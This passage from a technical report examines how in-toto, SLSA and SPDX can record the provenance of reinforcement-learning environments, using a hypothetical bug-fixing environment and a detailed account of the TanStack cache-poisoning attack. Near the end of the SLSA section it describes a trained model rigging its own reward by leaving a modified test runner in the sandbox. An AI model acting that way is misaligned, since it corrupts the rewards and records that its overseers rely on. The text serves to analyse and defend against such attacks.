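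Smaller efforts cover other parts of the chain. An internet draft submitted by Sharif gives each stage, from training data to model output, an attestation that refers to the previous stage. Project-Ame, a small private project, defines its own predicate types for bringing datasets into training pipelines. SLSA's *Dependency provenance* contains a draft predicate that records who brought a third-party package into an organisation, where it came from and which scans they ran. A lab could use this predicate, with few changes, for an environment it downloads from a public registry.

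Anyone can define a new predicate type by choosing an identifier and documenting the fields, and can propose it for in-toto's vetted set by opening an issue or a pull request. A type for environments might hold the digests of the grader and tasks, the judge model's name and prompt, the reward formula and the sandbox limits. Existing tools could immediately check the signature and subject of an attestation that used this type, but each lab would have to write code to interpret the fields. Writing such a type looks like a few weeks' work, and getting vendors to agree on it would probably take longer.

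### Dishonest signers

in-toto's specification assumes that functionaries are not malicious. A signature lets investigators trace a false claim to a key, but it doesn't prevent the claim. Sigstore's *In-Toto Attestations* gives a command that signs whatever predicate is in a local file. The operator of the test server could write in that file that the grader passed every test, without running any, and the attestation would be valid.

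Torres-Arias and colleagues treat a dishonest functionary as equivalent to a stolen key, and they argue that the damage depends on which key it is. Applied to repo-repair, their analysis gives roughly this:

| Key | What its holder could do | Safeguard in the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Write tests that accept wrong fixes | Two reviewers |
| One reviewer | Approve a bad task | The second reviewer |
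| Build server | Alter the container image | None for the image itself |
| Test server | Invent a test result | None |
| Release manager | Very little | The archive must match the build |
| Project owner | Replace the whole layout | None |

They also describe a functionary who keeps files that a step should have deleted. In a bug-fixing environment, those files could be the Git history that contains the fix. A DELETE rule would normally catch this, but a broad ALLOW rule placed before it would accept the files.

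According to the paper that introduced in-toto, it could have addressed between 83% and 100% of 30 past supply-chain attacks, depending on how a project deployed it. This is strong evidence for ordinary software, where most attackers came from outside and changed files between steps, but weaker evidence for training environments, where a task author can do harm by writing a bad test as part of their normal work.

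Thresholds make an attack harder only if one intruder can't reach all the keys. In the second LiteLLM compromise, in October 2026, the attacker had stolen both tokens needed for a release. A threshold of two would not have helped if the signing keys had been as easy to reach. Thresholds also require the signers to report identical results. This works for a review, but two models that write the same task will produce different files, and two builds of the same image often differ in their timestamps.

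### Steps that nobody recorded

A link contains only what the recording tool captured. If the build downloads a Python package and the tool hashes only the files in src, the link will omit the package, and "DISALLOW *" can't catch it. Slides from KubeCon India describe Witness, an in-toto tool that monitors a step as it runs and records the processes, files and network calls it observes. But a monitor can't record what happens while it isn't running. The runtime traces from cicd-sensor, a monitor for build systems, include the times when monitoring started and stopped, and they cover only that period. If a provider changed the judge model without notice, the change would not appear in any of these records, because it isn't a step in the layout.

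An attacker may also delete or hide an attestation. Sigstore advises designing checks so that a missing attestation leads to rejection. If a lab rejects an environment only when it sees a failed grader test, an attacker can get the environment accepted by deleting the failed result. The lab can prevent this by accepting only environments with a signed passing result.

### Tasks written by machines

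Because a functionary can be an automated script, an agent that writes tasks can have its own key and sign its own links. The link format has no dedicated field for the agent's model version or instructions. These details could go in the link's environment section, but in-toto doesn't specify that section's contents, and the standard verification doesn't check it. Pedigree's *Predicate Specification* (2026), a draft from a small project, fits better because it records whether a person or an AI wrote a commit, which model generated it, what instructions the agent had and whether a human approved the result. An agent that commits each task separately could use it unchanged.

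The review step is harder to adapt. If two people each spend ten minutes on every task, reviewing 1,000 tasks takes about 333 person-hours, so most teams will presumably check a sample or have another model do the review. The layout can't distinguish either of these from a full human review, because two scripts with two keys satisfy a threshold of two, as do two people who sign for all 1,000 tasks after reading 20. Artifact rules can't require that people read at least 50 of the tasks. An inspection could count signed reviews of individual tasks, which would show the sample size but not how carefully anyone had read.

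When a vendor supplies the tasks, the lab may not know the vendor's process well enough to write steps for it. A sublayout lets the vendor define those steps in a layout it signs itself. The lab's rules then apply to what went into the vendor's first step and what came out of its last one. The lab can still examine the steps in between, but the vendor decides what they are. in-toto doesn't check whether those steps are adequate, so a sublayout with no review step could still pass verification.

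### Keys and expiry dates

All of these checks depend on the project owner's key. A client will accept an attacker's layout if it has the wrong key or if the owner has lost control of the right one. in-toto also doesn't stop an attacker from supplying an older layout that hasn't expired, which could still list a reviewer the project has since removed. The specification recommends distributing layouts and keys through The Update Framework, a separate system for secure software updates.

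To revoke a functionary's key, the owner publishes a new layout without it. Torres-Arias and colleagues point out that this automatically invalidates everything the functionary signed. For a build server, the remedy may be to run the build again. If an author of 300 tasks turns out to be dishonest, 290 of the tasks may still be sound, but the environment loses those too unless someone else reviews and signs them.

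Clients must not trust a layout after its expiry date. That rule suits someone about to install software, but an investigator may need to check repo-repair a year after a training run, when the layout has expired and the project has replaced several keys. The lab should keep the layout, the links and the public keys from the day of training. A signed summary like the one in SLSA's guest post is also useful, because it records the digest of the rules, the attestations checked, the time and the result. The demonstration rejects summaries more than a day old, which is sensible when installing software, but an investigator would have to disable that limit.

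## What SLSA levels guarantee for environment packages and grader code

An in-toto layout relies on the build server's own record of what went into repo-repair's container image. SLSA addresses this by setting requirements for the server. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) traces SLSA to an internal Google system that stopped employees from changing production software alone. Google published a general version in 2021 and soon gave it to the Open Source Security Foundation.

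SLSA 1.2, the current version, has two tracks, each with its own levels. The Build track covers how a builder turns source into a package, and the Source track covers how changes get into the source. A package can reach a high level on one track and a low level on the other. If anyone on the team can change repo-repair's grader without review, a level 3 builder guarantees only that the package contains the unreviewed grader unaltered.

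### Build levels

| Build level | What the builder must do | Attack on repo-repair that it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generate provenance automatically | None, though it exposes mistakes such as a release from the wrong commit |
| 2 | Run on hosted machines, and generate and sign the provenance itself | An intruder alters the image in the registry and edits its provenance to match |
| 3 | Keep builds from affecting each other, and keep the signing key away from the build steps | Another build tampers with the release build or steals the key and forges provenance |

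At level 1 the provenance can be unsigned, and SLSA's *Build* describes it as trivial to forge. An intruder who replaced repo-repair's image could write matching provenance in a text editor. At level 2 the intruder would also need the builder's signature. But the environment's developers write the build steps, and at this level those steps may be able to access the signing key. SLSA requires some protection against this at level 2 but sets no minimum strength.

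At SLSA Build Level 3, each build gets a fresh machine or container, the build steps can't reach the key that signs the provenance, and no build can put false entries into a cache that another build uses. Level 3 doesn't protect against the platform's administrators, restrict what a build downloads from the internet, or stop authors from writing careless or harmful build steps.

Many environments would probably start at a low SLSA level. A Python package that an author builds on a laptop and pushes to a registry can reach only level 1. An environment that an agent assembles in an interactive session might not reach level 1, which requires a consistent build process so that other people know what a correct build looks like. Teams that need large machines sometimes attach their own to a hosted build service. If one of those machines generates the provenance, it has to meet all the requirements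 of the claimed level itself.

SLSA's build provenance has no field for the level, so the lab keeps a list of the builders it recognises, with their public keys and the highest level it trusts each one to meet, and looks up the builder that signed the provenance. It should then apply an acceptance rule that compares the builder, source repository and build settings with the expected values and rejects any unrecognised setting. This second check matters as much as the level because an attacker could copy repo-repair's repository, change the grader and build the copy on the same level 3 builder. The provenance would be genuine, and only the repository name would reveal the attack.

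The lab also needs to know which values to expect. The environment's producer can publish them through a channel the lab can authenticate. Otherwise, the lab can accept the first version it sees and look for differences in later ones, which works only if the first version was sound.

### Provenance for repo-repair's image

If GitHub Actions, GitHub's hosted automation service, built repo-repair's image, the provenance might look like this. The digests are invented, and placeholders in angle brackets replace long identifiers. The surrounding in-toto statement gives the image's digest as its subject.

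```json
{
  "buildDefinition": {
    "buildType": "<GitHub Actions workflow v1>",
    "externalParameters": {
      "workflow": {
        "repository": "<repo-repair repository>",
        "ref": "refs/heads/main",
        "path": ".github/workflows/build-image.yml"
      }
    },
    "resolvedDependencies": [
      { "uri": "<repo-repair repository>",
        "digest": { "gitCommit": "8b41..." } }
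    ]
  },
  "runDetails": {
    "builder": { "id": "<GitHub-hosted runner>" },
    "metadata": { "invocationId": "<run 5120>" },
    "byproducts": [
      { "name": "build.log",
        "digest": { "sha256": "e07d..." } }
    ]
  }
}
```

The buildType specifies how software should interpret the other fields. The externalParameters are the choices that someone outside the platform made when starting the build, here a repository, a branch and a workflow file (the script that GitHub Actions runs). The resolvedDependencies are the artifacts that the build fetched, so the branch name appears under the parameters and the exact commit under the dependencies. The builder field identifies the platform that the lab has to trust. The byproducts field lists files produced during the build, such as logs, that may help an investigation.

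Suppose the workflow also downloads tasks.tar, an archive of the 1,000 tasks, from a storage bucket, and someone replaces the archive between Monday's build and Friday's.

| | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Image digest | 3fa2 | b96e |
| externalParameters | main, build-image.yml | main, build-image.yml |
| resolvedDependencies | commit 8b41 | commit 8b41 |
| builder | GitHub-hosted runner | GitHub-hosted runner |
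| Digest of tasks.tar (not in the provenance) | 60c9 | 17d4 |

Both builds could meet level 3. The image digest changed while the commit stayed the same, but this happens whenever a build includes a timestamp, so nobody would find the change unusual.

The archive is missing because the build platform might not detect what the build script downloads. The platform fetches the source, prepares a machine and starts the script, which can then download anything. SLSA therefore requires only a best effort at listing dependencies, even at level 3. A base image that the Dockerfile names by a movable tag can go unrecorded for the same reason.

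At level 2 the build script may supply the list of dependencies, so an attacker who controls the script can falsify the list. The team could instead pass the archive's digest as an external parameter, since a level 3 builder must record every external parameter, but the lab would then have to update its acceptance rule for every new set of tasks.

The neatest solution is to commit the archive's digest to the repository and make the build fail if the download doesn't match. The commit then pins the tasks as well as the code, and the acceptance rule can stay the same. The lab has to confirm that the workflow performs the check, which it can do by reading the workflow at that commit.

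SLSA's first draft had a fourth level that required builders to list every dependency and block all other downloads. The project removed that level before version 1.0 and says a future level 4 may or may not bring those requirements back.

### The TanStack attack

TanStack is an open-source project whose JavaScript libraries for web applications get millions of downloads a week. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the JavaScript package registry, in about six minutes. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the attacker never modified the workflow that publishes the packages. The malicious versions had valid provenance that named the correct repository, branch and workflow.

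TanStack's *Postmortem* reconstructs the attack from GitHub's and npm's logs. On 10 May the attacker copied the project's repository under an unrelated name so that searches for copies would miss it. The next morning they used the copy to propose a change called "WIP: simplify history build". TanStack had a workflow that built the code in each proposed change to measure its effect on package size. The workflow used a GitHub trigger that runs with the main repository's privileges and skips the usual approval for first-time contributors, so the attacker's code ran automatically.

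The workflow's author had seen some of this danger and limited the job to read-only permissions, but GitHub's cache uses a separate credential that those permissions don't control. At 11:29 UTC the job saved a 1.1-gigabyte cache of packages, including the attacker's files, under the exact name the release workflow would look for. Two minutes later the attacker changed the proposal so that it altered no files, closed it and deleted the branch, but the cache remained.

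Nearly eight hours after that, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the cache and ran the attacker's code. npm accepts packages from TanStack if the request carries a short-lived token that GitHub issues to the release workflow, so the project doesn't have to store a password. The malicious code found this token in the memory of the machine running the build and used it to send its own packages straight to npm. The project's tests had failed, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step. A minute after the first merge, a second merge started another release with the same cache, and that release published a second malicious version of each package.

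An outside researcher reported the attack about 20 minutes after the packages appeared. TanStack had no internal alerting, and admits it was lucky that the malicious code broke the tests, because a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours.

The malware stole credentials from the machines that installed it and used them to infect other projects' packages. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the attack affected the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems. The malware also reached PyPI. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) lists an infected PyPI release of mistralai, a library that a grader could use to call a judge model.

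Kurmi and several others wrote that the malicious packages carried valid Build level 3 attestations, which would mean the attack defeated the highest level SLSA offers. The SLSA project replied that npm's provenance meets only level 2, and that the build broke three of the isolation rules for level 3. One run had poisoned another run's cache, the attacker's code had persisted from one build to the next, and the build steps could access the signing credential.

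SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its published requirements support its account. The level 3 requirements explicitly forbid cache poisoning, and a platform that enforced this rule would have blocked the attacker's route. Enforcing it wouldn't have fixed the misconfigured workflow. SLSA concedes that its levels don't cover this mistake and that it lets attackers steal publishing credentials in other ways.

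Checking the provenance more carefully would have done little good, because the builder, repository and workflow were all the expected ones. The Source track wouldn't have helped either, since TanStack never merged the attacker's code. Checking whether the build succeeded might have helped, because both release runs failed and should not have produced any packages. Provenance normally includes the run's identifier, so a lab could look up the run and refuse any environment whose build run failed. It would have to wait for the run to finish, because the first malicious packages reached npm eight seconds before their run ended.

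On GitHub, a project can reach level 3 by building with a shared workflow instead of writing its own. According to SLSA, this moves trust from each developer to whoever controls the shared workflow. A team that does this for repo-repair should still check whether the shared workflow restores a cache and who can write to that cache.

### Shared caches in environment builds

Caching is useful for environment builds because installing an old repository's dependencies can take minutes. At three minutes per image, building 1,000 task images from scratch takes 50 machine-hours. Environments also accept contributions from outsiders, and reviewers must run a contributed task's code to confirm that the hidden tests fail on the broken program and pass on the fixed one. A task collection can't easily skip this check, whereas TanStack's size check was optional.

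Suppose a stranger proposes a new task for repo-repair. During the automatic check, the task's code puts a modified copy of pytest, the program that runs the hidden tests, into the shared cache. The maintainers reject the task, but when they build and release a new image the next day, the build restores the cache. The image now contains a test runner that reports certain failures as passes. The grader script, tasks and Git history are clean, and every provenance field is accurate.

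SLSA recommends naming each cache entry after a digest of everything that went into it, including tools and settings. This prevents accidental mix-ups, but an attacker who can write to the cache can work out the right name and store something else under it, as happened at TanStack. So under SLSA, only the platform should be able to write to the cache, unless each entry has its own level 3 provenance.

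Teams on an ordinary hosted service can get most of this protection by giving jobs that run outsiders' code a separate cache, or none. They can also build releases with an empty cache, which takes longer but only happens once per release. If that's too slow, the build can check every restored package against the digest in the lock file before installing it. SLSA requires a build to give the same output with or without the cache, so teams can test this by building an image both ways and comparing the installed files. Timestamps will differ, but packages such as pytest should otherwise be the same in both images.

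TanStack deleted all its cache entries on the evening of the attack, rewrote the size check and pinned the third-party tools in its workflows to exact commits. A lab that found a poisoned cache would also have to identify every image built since the poisoning and every training run that used one. Provenance would help identify the images because it records when and where each build ran, but it doesn't normally record which cache entries a build restored.

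### Source levels and a one-line grader change

In the altered grader described earlier, a crashed test run counts as a pass because one line in the crash-handling branch was changed from "return 0" to "return 1". Each higher level of SLSA's Source track makes it harder to get this change into repo-repair unnoticed.

| Source level | Requirement | Effect on the grader change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version control | The altered grader has its own revision identifier, but the person who made the change may be able to erase it from the history |
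| 2 | Permanent history, and a record of who changed what and when | The change stays visible under the account that made it |
| 3 | Rules that the project enforces without gaps | A required test of the grader can block the change |
| 4 | Agreement of two trusted people to every change | One stolen account isn't enough |

Version control alone identifies revisions, which helps an investigator who already knows which revision a run used. It proves little about who made a change, because Git lets anyone enter any author name. The TanStack attacker gave the malicious commit an author name imitating Anthropic's Claude. At level 2, the hosting service records which account submitted each change and prevents anyone from rewriting the branch or moving a release tag.

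At level 3 the project chooses its own rules and the hosting service enforces them. A rule for repo-repair could require every change to pass a test on known attempts, including one that crashes and must score 0. The service also has to track whether a rule was ever switched off. If an administrator disables the rule, pushes a change and enables it again, the project can claim enforcement only from the next revision onwards. An intruder used the LiteLLM owner's token to switch off a restriction, and a record like this would have shown the lapse if LiteLLM had kept one.

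Level 4 requires two trusted people to approve the final version of a change. If the author edits it after approval, they have to review it again. Two-person review doesn't help if both reviewers are dishonest or if one approves without reading. SLSA lists these as threats it doesn't currently address, along with harmful changes that look harmless. The grader line could be such a change. A message such as "stop penalising the model for sandbox failures" sounds reasonable because sandboxes do fail for reasons unrelated to the model, and a busy reviewer might not notice that the model can also crash the sandbox.

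Exceptions to the review rule are another weakness. SLSA gives the example of a project that reviews everything except documentation, where an attacker hides a program in a file named like a help page. Environment teams may want to exempt the tasks folder because it is large and changes often, which would let people edit hidden tests without review. Those tests are programs that determine the reward, so someone who can edit them has much the same power as someone who can edit the grader.

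Tasks written by agents fit SLSA's source track badly. SLSA defines source as something that people wrote or reviewed, and level 4 counts only humans as trusted persons. A project can permanently exempt a trusted program from review, but only if no single person can alter the program's code or identity. An agent that takes instructions from one engineer would not qualify. If nobody reviews an agent's tasks, it's more accurate to treat them as build output, with provenance that names the agent and its inputs.

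### Task data outside Git

Many teams keep large task sets in a storage bucket. SLSA doesn't require Git, so a storage system could in principle earn a Source level if it gave each version a permanent identifier, kept its history and issued a signed summary of each version's level. A version without that summary is at level 0, so task sets in an ordinary bucket are at level 0 even if the grader that reads them is at level 4.

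Committing the archive's digest to the repository brings the data partly under the Source track. Replacing the tasks then requires a visible change to a protected file, with two approvals at level 4. Git LFS, an extension for large files, similarly stores the content elsewhere and keeps a small text file with its SHA-256 digest in the repository.

But the reviewers would only see one digest replace another, so they couldn't tell whether the new archive fixes a typo or rewrites 300 hidden tests. SLSA requires hosting services to show text changes in readable form, and recommends doing the same for other files where possible. For repo-repair, a script could unpack both archives and list the differences. It would be simpler to keep the instructions and hidden tests in Git as text and use the bucket only for the repository snapshots, which rarely change and already have commit identifiers.

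A Source level also covers only the period after the project adopts the controls. If the team moves its tasks into a protected repository in June, the level does not establish how the tasks got there or who edited them in May.

Task sets contain code copied from many repositories, and its owners may demand its removal. SLSA allows a project to remove content from its history for legal or privacy reasons, but in Git this changes the identifiers of all later commits. If a training record refers to one of the old commits, that commit will no longer be in the project's repository. The lab can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of what it trained on, if the law allows.

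### Draft tracks for dependencies and build machines

*Tracks*, an SLSA working draft, includes two more tracks that are not part of version 1.2. SLSA warns that it may change or discard the draft at any time.

The Dependency track would cover how an organisation brings third-party software into its builds. At level 1 the organisation records each package's identity. At level 2 every package, including indirect dependencies, comes through a route that the organisation has set up, which checks identities and signs a record of the rules it applied. Level 3 makes the route impossible to bypass and prevents a malicious package from tampering with the record about itself or other packages. The draft cites Shai Hulud, the family of worms behind the TanStack attack, as the threat that level 3 addresses.

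For repo-repair, this would fill much of the gap in resolvedDependencies, at least for Python packages. It's meant for organisations that only use other people's software, so a lab that downloads environments could adopt it. It covers dependencies at build time, so it would not cover packages that a sandbox installs at the start of each rollout unless the lab sent them through the same route.

The Build Environment track would check the machines that run the builds. The platform would issue provenance for its machine images and compare each machine's state at startup with known good values. At the track's level 3, the hardware would measure and report the machine's state. This would help a lab detect tampering with the build machines, which Build level 3 largely assumes are intact.

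### Whether a training run can be a build

SLSA defines a build as a process that turns input artifacts into output artifacts, and an artifact can be any fixed piece of data. A training run is a build by this definition because it takes starting weights, training code and environments such as repo-repair, and produces a checkpoint.

Soon after SLSA reached version 1.0, Google (2023) argued that training a model can be treated like building software, with training data as a dependency. Google concluded that SLSA needs no special extension for machine learning, although describing datasets and pretrained models would take more work. If someone later found a flaw in a training library or a grader, a lab with provenance records for its models could look up which ones to retrain.

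Several features that make training look unlike a build don't matter under SLSA's rules. SLSA sets no time limit on builds and doesn't require them to be reproducible, so training can be long and involve randomness. Level 3 permits calls to a judge model on another company's servers, because its isolation rule allows outside influence that the build itself requests. A lab whose training platform generates and signs its own provenance could therefore claim level 2 without changing how it trains.

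The existing fields can also hold most of what investigators would want. Tan and colleagues propose a record for training runs that includes start and end times, a checksum of the training logs, and hashes of the random seeds and software versions. The logs could go under byproducts and the seeds under externalParameters. But a hash only lets an investigator confirm a seed they already have, so the lab should keep the seed as well.

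Level 3 is much harder to reach. Chaudhuri and colleagues, who include a lead designer of SLSA, point out that training is long, expensive and difficult to sandbox, and often involves improvised steps that no script records. Many training libraries let engineers load new data or code into a run in progress. Level 3 allows such interventions only if the provenance lists them as external parameters. In a six-week run, engineers might lower the learning rate, remove a broken environment and restart a dozen times after hardware failures, and the platform would have to record all of these changes.

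The software that writes the provenance must also be outside the control of the people who start the run. In most labs, those people control the whole training program. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest standard trainers, similar to GitHub's shared workflows, that many teams would share and that support specialised AI chips.

They also describe ways to record a run's inputs without relying on researchers to declare them all. The libraries that read data and save checkpoints can log each use, but these logs miss any files researchers read some other way. The storage system's logs include every file access, but it's often hard to tell which dataset a file belongs to. The strictest option is to have each job declare its inputs and run it in a sandbox that blocks everything else. This would catch an environment that downloads its tasks when training starts, but a company would have to impose it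 on every team.

A lab could make the problem smaller by treating each stretch of training between two saved checkpoints as a separate build. The earlier checkpoint would be an input, the later one would be the output, and any change the engineers made in between would become a parameter of the next build. This depends on nobody tampering with the checkpoints in storage. Google's library for signing models can sign each checkpoint to guard against tampering, but Chaudhuri and colleagues say the feature is off by default because signing such huge files causes delays.

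SLSA notes that an independent party could have exposed the poisoned TanStack packages by rebuilding them elsewhere and comparing the results. The randomness of training rules out this safeguard for large training runs. Even if a second lab could afford to repeat a run, the weights would differ, partly because the timing of slow rollouts affects which version of the model generates them.

The industry groups have so far concentrated on signing finished models. OpenSSF's AI working group plans to extend signatures to datasets and then to other machine-learning artifacts. According to OpenSSF, Marcela Melara of Intel Labs presented early work at one of the group's talks on provenance and on using GPUs and other protected hardware to check integrity. SLSA's draft has no track for models or data. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) left open, among other questions, whether SLSA needs extra fields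 for datasets and how to protect a training run's provenance from tampering before anyone signs it. Google (2025) says that signing protects a model's users only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

That assumption is weaker in reinforcement learning, because the training infrastructure runs code that the model wrote. TanStack's attacker had to trick the project into running a stranger's code near its release process. A training run on repo-repair runs the model's code in every rollout as a matter of course, and then runs the hidden tests in the same sandbox. If the model left a modified test runner there, T would be 1 for a bug it never fixed.

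SLSA Level 3 would not prevent a model from rigging its own rewards. It protects the signing key and other builds from the build steps, but the trainer, the grader and the model's code are all steps in the same build. The platform could meet every requirement and sign an accurate record of a run in which the rewards were rigged.

The lab has to draw that boundary itself. For repo-repair, it could copy only the model's changes to the source code into a fresh container, run the hidden tests there, and keep all credentials out of both containers. This requires a second container per rollout, and the model could still try to attack the tests through the code it submits. The provenance would look much the same with or without the second container, so anyone relying on it would have to read the training code at the recorded commit to learn which design the lab used.

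## Describing an environment in SPDX

SLSA provenance records how a builder made repo-repair's container image, but it doesn't list everything inside the image and has no dedicated fields for tasks or models. SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) can record more of this information. Version 3.0, released in April 2024, added support for datasets and AI models, so one SPDX record can describe the image, the grader, the tasks and the model that trained on them.

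### Elements, relationships and profiles

An SPDX 3 record is a graph. Its nodes are elements, such as packages, files, datasets or people, and each has its own identifier. Each relationship runs from one element to one or more others and has a type. SPDX's *RelationshipType* lists the 59 allowed types, such as "trainedOn", which links a model to a dataset, and "hasInput", which links a build to a file.

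A relationship can also indicate whether its list of targets is complete. If repo-repair's image "contains" 212 Python packages and the record marks that list as complete, an investigator has some reason to rule out a package that isn't on it. Without that mark, a package could be missing from the list because nobody recorded it.

SPDX 3.0.1 groups its vocabulary into nine profiles. Only Core, which includes identifiers, digests and relationships, is mandatory. Four of the others matter most for an environment.

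| Profile | What it describes | Some of its fields |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Packages, files and parts of files | packageVersion, downloadLocation, primaryPurpose |
| Build | One run of a build | buildType, configSourceDigest, parameter, buildStartTime |
| Dataset | Data and how someone prepared it | datasetType, dataCollectionProcess, datasetUpdateMechanism, knownBias |
| AI | A model | typeOfModel, hyperparameter, informationAboutTraining, metric |

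The SPDX Build profile and SLSA provenance both record a build's type, source and parameters. But SLSA's higher levels require the build platform to generate and sign the record, while SPDX only defines the fields, so a developer could fill them in by hand after the build.

The AI and Dataset profiles also require little. According to SPDX's *AI* page, a record conforms to the profile if each model has exactly one declared licence and exactly one concluded licence (the licence that the record's creator judges to apply). The *Dataset* page has the same two rules for datasets. Other parts of the specification make a few basic fields mandatory, but a conformant record for a model still may not describe the model's training.

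### repo-repair as a graph

The fragment below describes one build of repo-repair and a checkpoint trained on its tasks. The syntax follows a sample record from the SPDX AI Working Group, but the digests and short identifiers are invented. A complete record would also need dates, suppliers, licences and details of who created it.

```json
{
  "@context": "<SPDX 3.0.1 context>",
  "@graph": [
    { "type": "software_Package",
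      "spdxId": "ex:image",
      "name": "repo-repair image",
      "software_primaryPurpose": "container",
      "verifiedUsing": [ { "type": "Hash",
        "algorithm": "sha256", "hashValue": "3fa2..." } ] },

    { "type": "software_Package",
      "spdxId": "ex:grader",
      "name": "repo-repair grader",
      "software_primaryPurpose": "application",
      "verifiedUsing": [ { "type": "Hash",
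        "algorithm": "sha256", "hashValue": "d82f..." } ] },

    { "type": "dataset_DatasetPackage",
      "spdxId": "ex:tasks",
      "name": "repo-repair tasks",
      "dataset_datasetType": [ "text" ],
      "dataset_dataCollectionProcess":
        "An agent wrote 1,000 tasks from repository changes. Two people reviewed 50.",
      "verifiedUsing": [ { "type": "Hash",
        "algorithm": "sha256", "hashValue": "60c9..." } ] },

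    { "type": "build_Build",
      "spdxId": "ex:build-5120",
      "build_buildType": "<GitHub Actions workflow v1>",
      "build_buildId": "5120" },

    { "type": "ai_AIPackage",
      "spdxId": "ex:checkpoint-900",
      "name": "bug-fixer, step 900",
      "ai_hyperparameter": [ { "type": "DictionaryEntry",
        "key": "learning rate", "value": "0.000001" } ],
      "ai_informationAboutTraining":
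        "Reinforcement learning. Reward = 0.8 T + 0.2 J." },

    { "type": "Relationship",
      "spdxId": "ex:r1",
      "from": "ex:build-5120",
      "relationshipType": "hasInput",
      "to": [ "ex:grader", "ex:tasks" ] },

    { "type": "Relationship",
      "spdxId": "ex:r2",
      "from": "ex:build-5120",
      "relationshipType": "hasOutput",
      "to": [ "ex:image" ] },

    { "type": "Relationship",
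      "spdxId": "ex:r3",
      "from": "ex:checkpoint-900",
      "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
      "to": [ "ex:tasks" ] }
  ]
}
```

The SPDX graph lists the task archive as a build input, while the SLSA provenance for the same image omitted it. SPDX is no better than SLSA at detecting downloads, so the archive is in the graph only because the person or tool that wrote the record had information about it.

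The sandbox configuration can be a file with a "configures" relationship to the image. The hidden tests can also be files, and "hasTest" can link each repository snapshot to its tests. But "hasTest" doesn't distinguish hidden tests from an ordinary test suite that anyone may read. The Dataset profile has a confidentiality field based on the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely people may share information. That field doesn't cover whether the model can open a file during a rollout.

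The judge model would be a second AI package, with its dated name as the version and no digest. The best relationship type for linking the grader to it is probably "hasProvidedDependency", which is for something the software needs but doesn't include. "dependsOn" and "usesTool" would also be defensible, so two vendors could describe the same arrangement differently. A lab searching for every environment that used a particular judge would need to look for all three types.

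### Typed fields, free text and extensions

The fragment puts a good deal of information into sentences. A person can read these, but software can't search them reliably.

| Fact about repo-repair | Place in SPDX 3.0 | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Digests of the image, grader and tasks | verifiedUsing | Typed field |
| Workflow, commit and times of the packaging build | Build fields | Typed fields |
| Tasks the model trained on | trainedOn | Typed relationship |
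| Learning rate | hyperparameter | Key and value, with no standard keys |
| How the tasks were written | dataCollectionProcess | Free text |
| How the tasks change between versions | datasetUpdateMechanism | Free text |
| Reward formula | informationAboutTraining | Free text |
| Time and memory limits | Separate configuration file | Typed link to the file, but no fields for the limits |
| The grader's role in training | None | Extension |
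| Number of rollouts per task | None | Extension |

SPDX defines the *informationAboutTraining* field as a single string, so the reward formula, the judge's prompt and a description of the grader could all end up in one paragraph. The field's page mentions reinforcement learning only as an example of an algorithm someone might name, alongside stochastic gradient descent.

The reward weights could go under hyperparameter instead, with "test weight" as the key and "0.8" as the value. Software could then read the number, although another lab might name the key "test_coef". SPDX's *hyperparameter* page describes hyperparameters as settings defined before training, but engineers might lower the weight to 0.7 in the third week of a run. They could add a second entry with the same key, but entries have no dates, so the record wouldn't show which rollouts used which weight.

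When an agent writes the tasks, typed fields can hold only part of the information about their origin. SPDX has an element type for software agents, and an element of this type can be listed as a dataset's originator. That element has no dedicated fields for the agent's model version or instructions, so these would probably go into dataCollectionProcess with everything else about how the tasks were created.

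Facts with no suitable field need an extension, a class of extra fields that a user defines and attaches to an element. A relationship is also an element in SPDX, so a lab could link the grader to the checkpoint and attach to that relationship an extension containing the reward formula and the digest of the judge's prompt. The lab couldn't add a "rewardedBy" relationship, because the list of types is closed. It would have to use "other", which SPDX defines as having no direction, and record in the extension which element graded which.

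*System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0*, a beta specification from the Object Management Group, requires software that conforms to the Extension profile to import and export records with extensions, so those tools can exchange the data. Another lab's software would still need special code to use the reward formula, as it would for a new in-toto predicate type.

### Tracing a faulty grader

Suppose the repo-repair team releases two builds with the same tasks but different graders, and someone later finds a fault in the second grader.

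| Build | Grader | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5120 | d82f | 60c9 |
| 5164 | 91ab (faulty) | 60c9 |

An investigator starts at the faulty grader, 91ab, and finds that it was an input to build 5164. That build also used tasks 60c9, and checkpoint 900 was trained on those tasks. But starting from the sound grader, d82f, leads through build 5120 to the same tasks and checkpoint. The graph therefore shows that the checkpoint could have been trained with the faulty grader, but not whether it was.

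The problem comes from using "trainedOn" in the obvious way, to link a model to its training data. SPDX allows any element as the target, so the team could create an element for each version of the environment, containing the image, grader and tasks, and also link the checkpoint to the version it was trained on. The investigator could then tell the two builds apart. The direct link to the tasks is still worth keeping, because general-purpose tools may look only for datasets when they follow "trainedOn".

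The team could also describe the training run as a Build element, with the environment version as an input and the checkpoint as an output. This is closer to what happened, and it gives the run its own start time, end time and parameters. Neither approach identifies the grader as the source of the reward. An investigator would have to infer that from the grader's name or find it in an extension.

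### How the working group chose the fields

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI and Dataset profiles were developed. In 2021 the SPDX community formed a working group, open to anyone, that met online for an hour a week. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, though only 20 of them had attended more than six.

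The group listed every field that might be useful, then compared the list with existing forms of documentation, including model cards (short public descriptions of a model) and datasheets (their equivalent for datasets). It kept a field only if the field was relevant, SPDX could represent it, and the group agreed it was necessary. Starting in May 2023, the group published two release candidates for comment and accepted 16 of the 20 changes submitted.

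It cut 103 candidate fields to 36. The paper counts 20 in the AI profile and 18 in the Dataset profile, which adds up to 38 rather than 36, perhaps because some fields belong to both. Five of the AI fields and six of the Dataset fields are mandatory.

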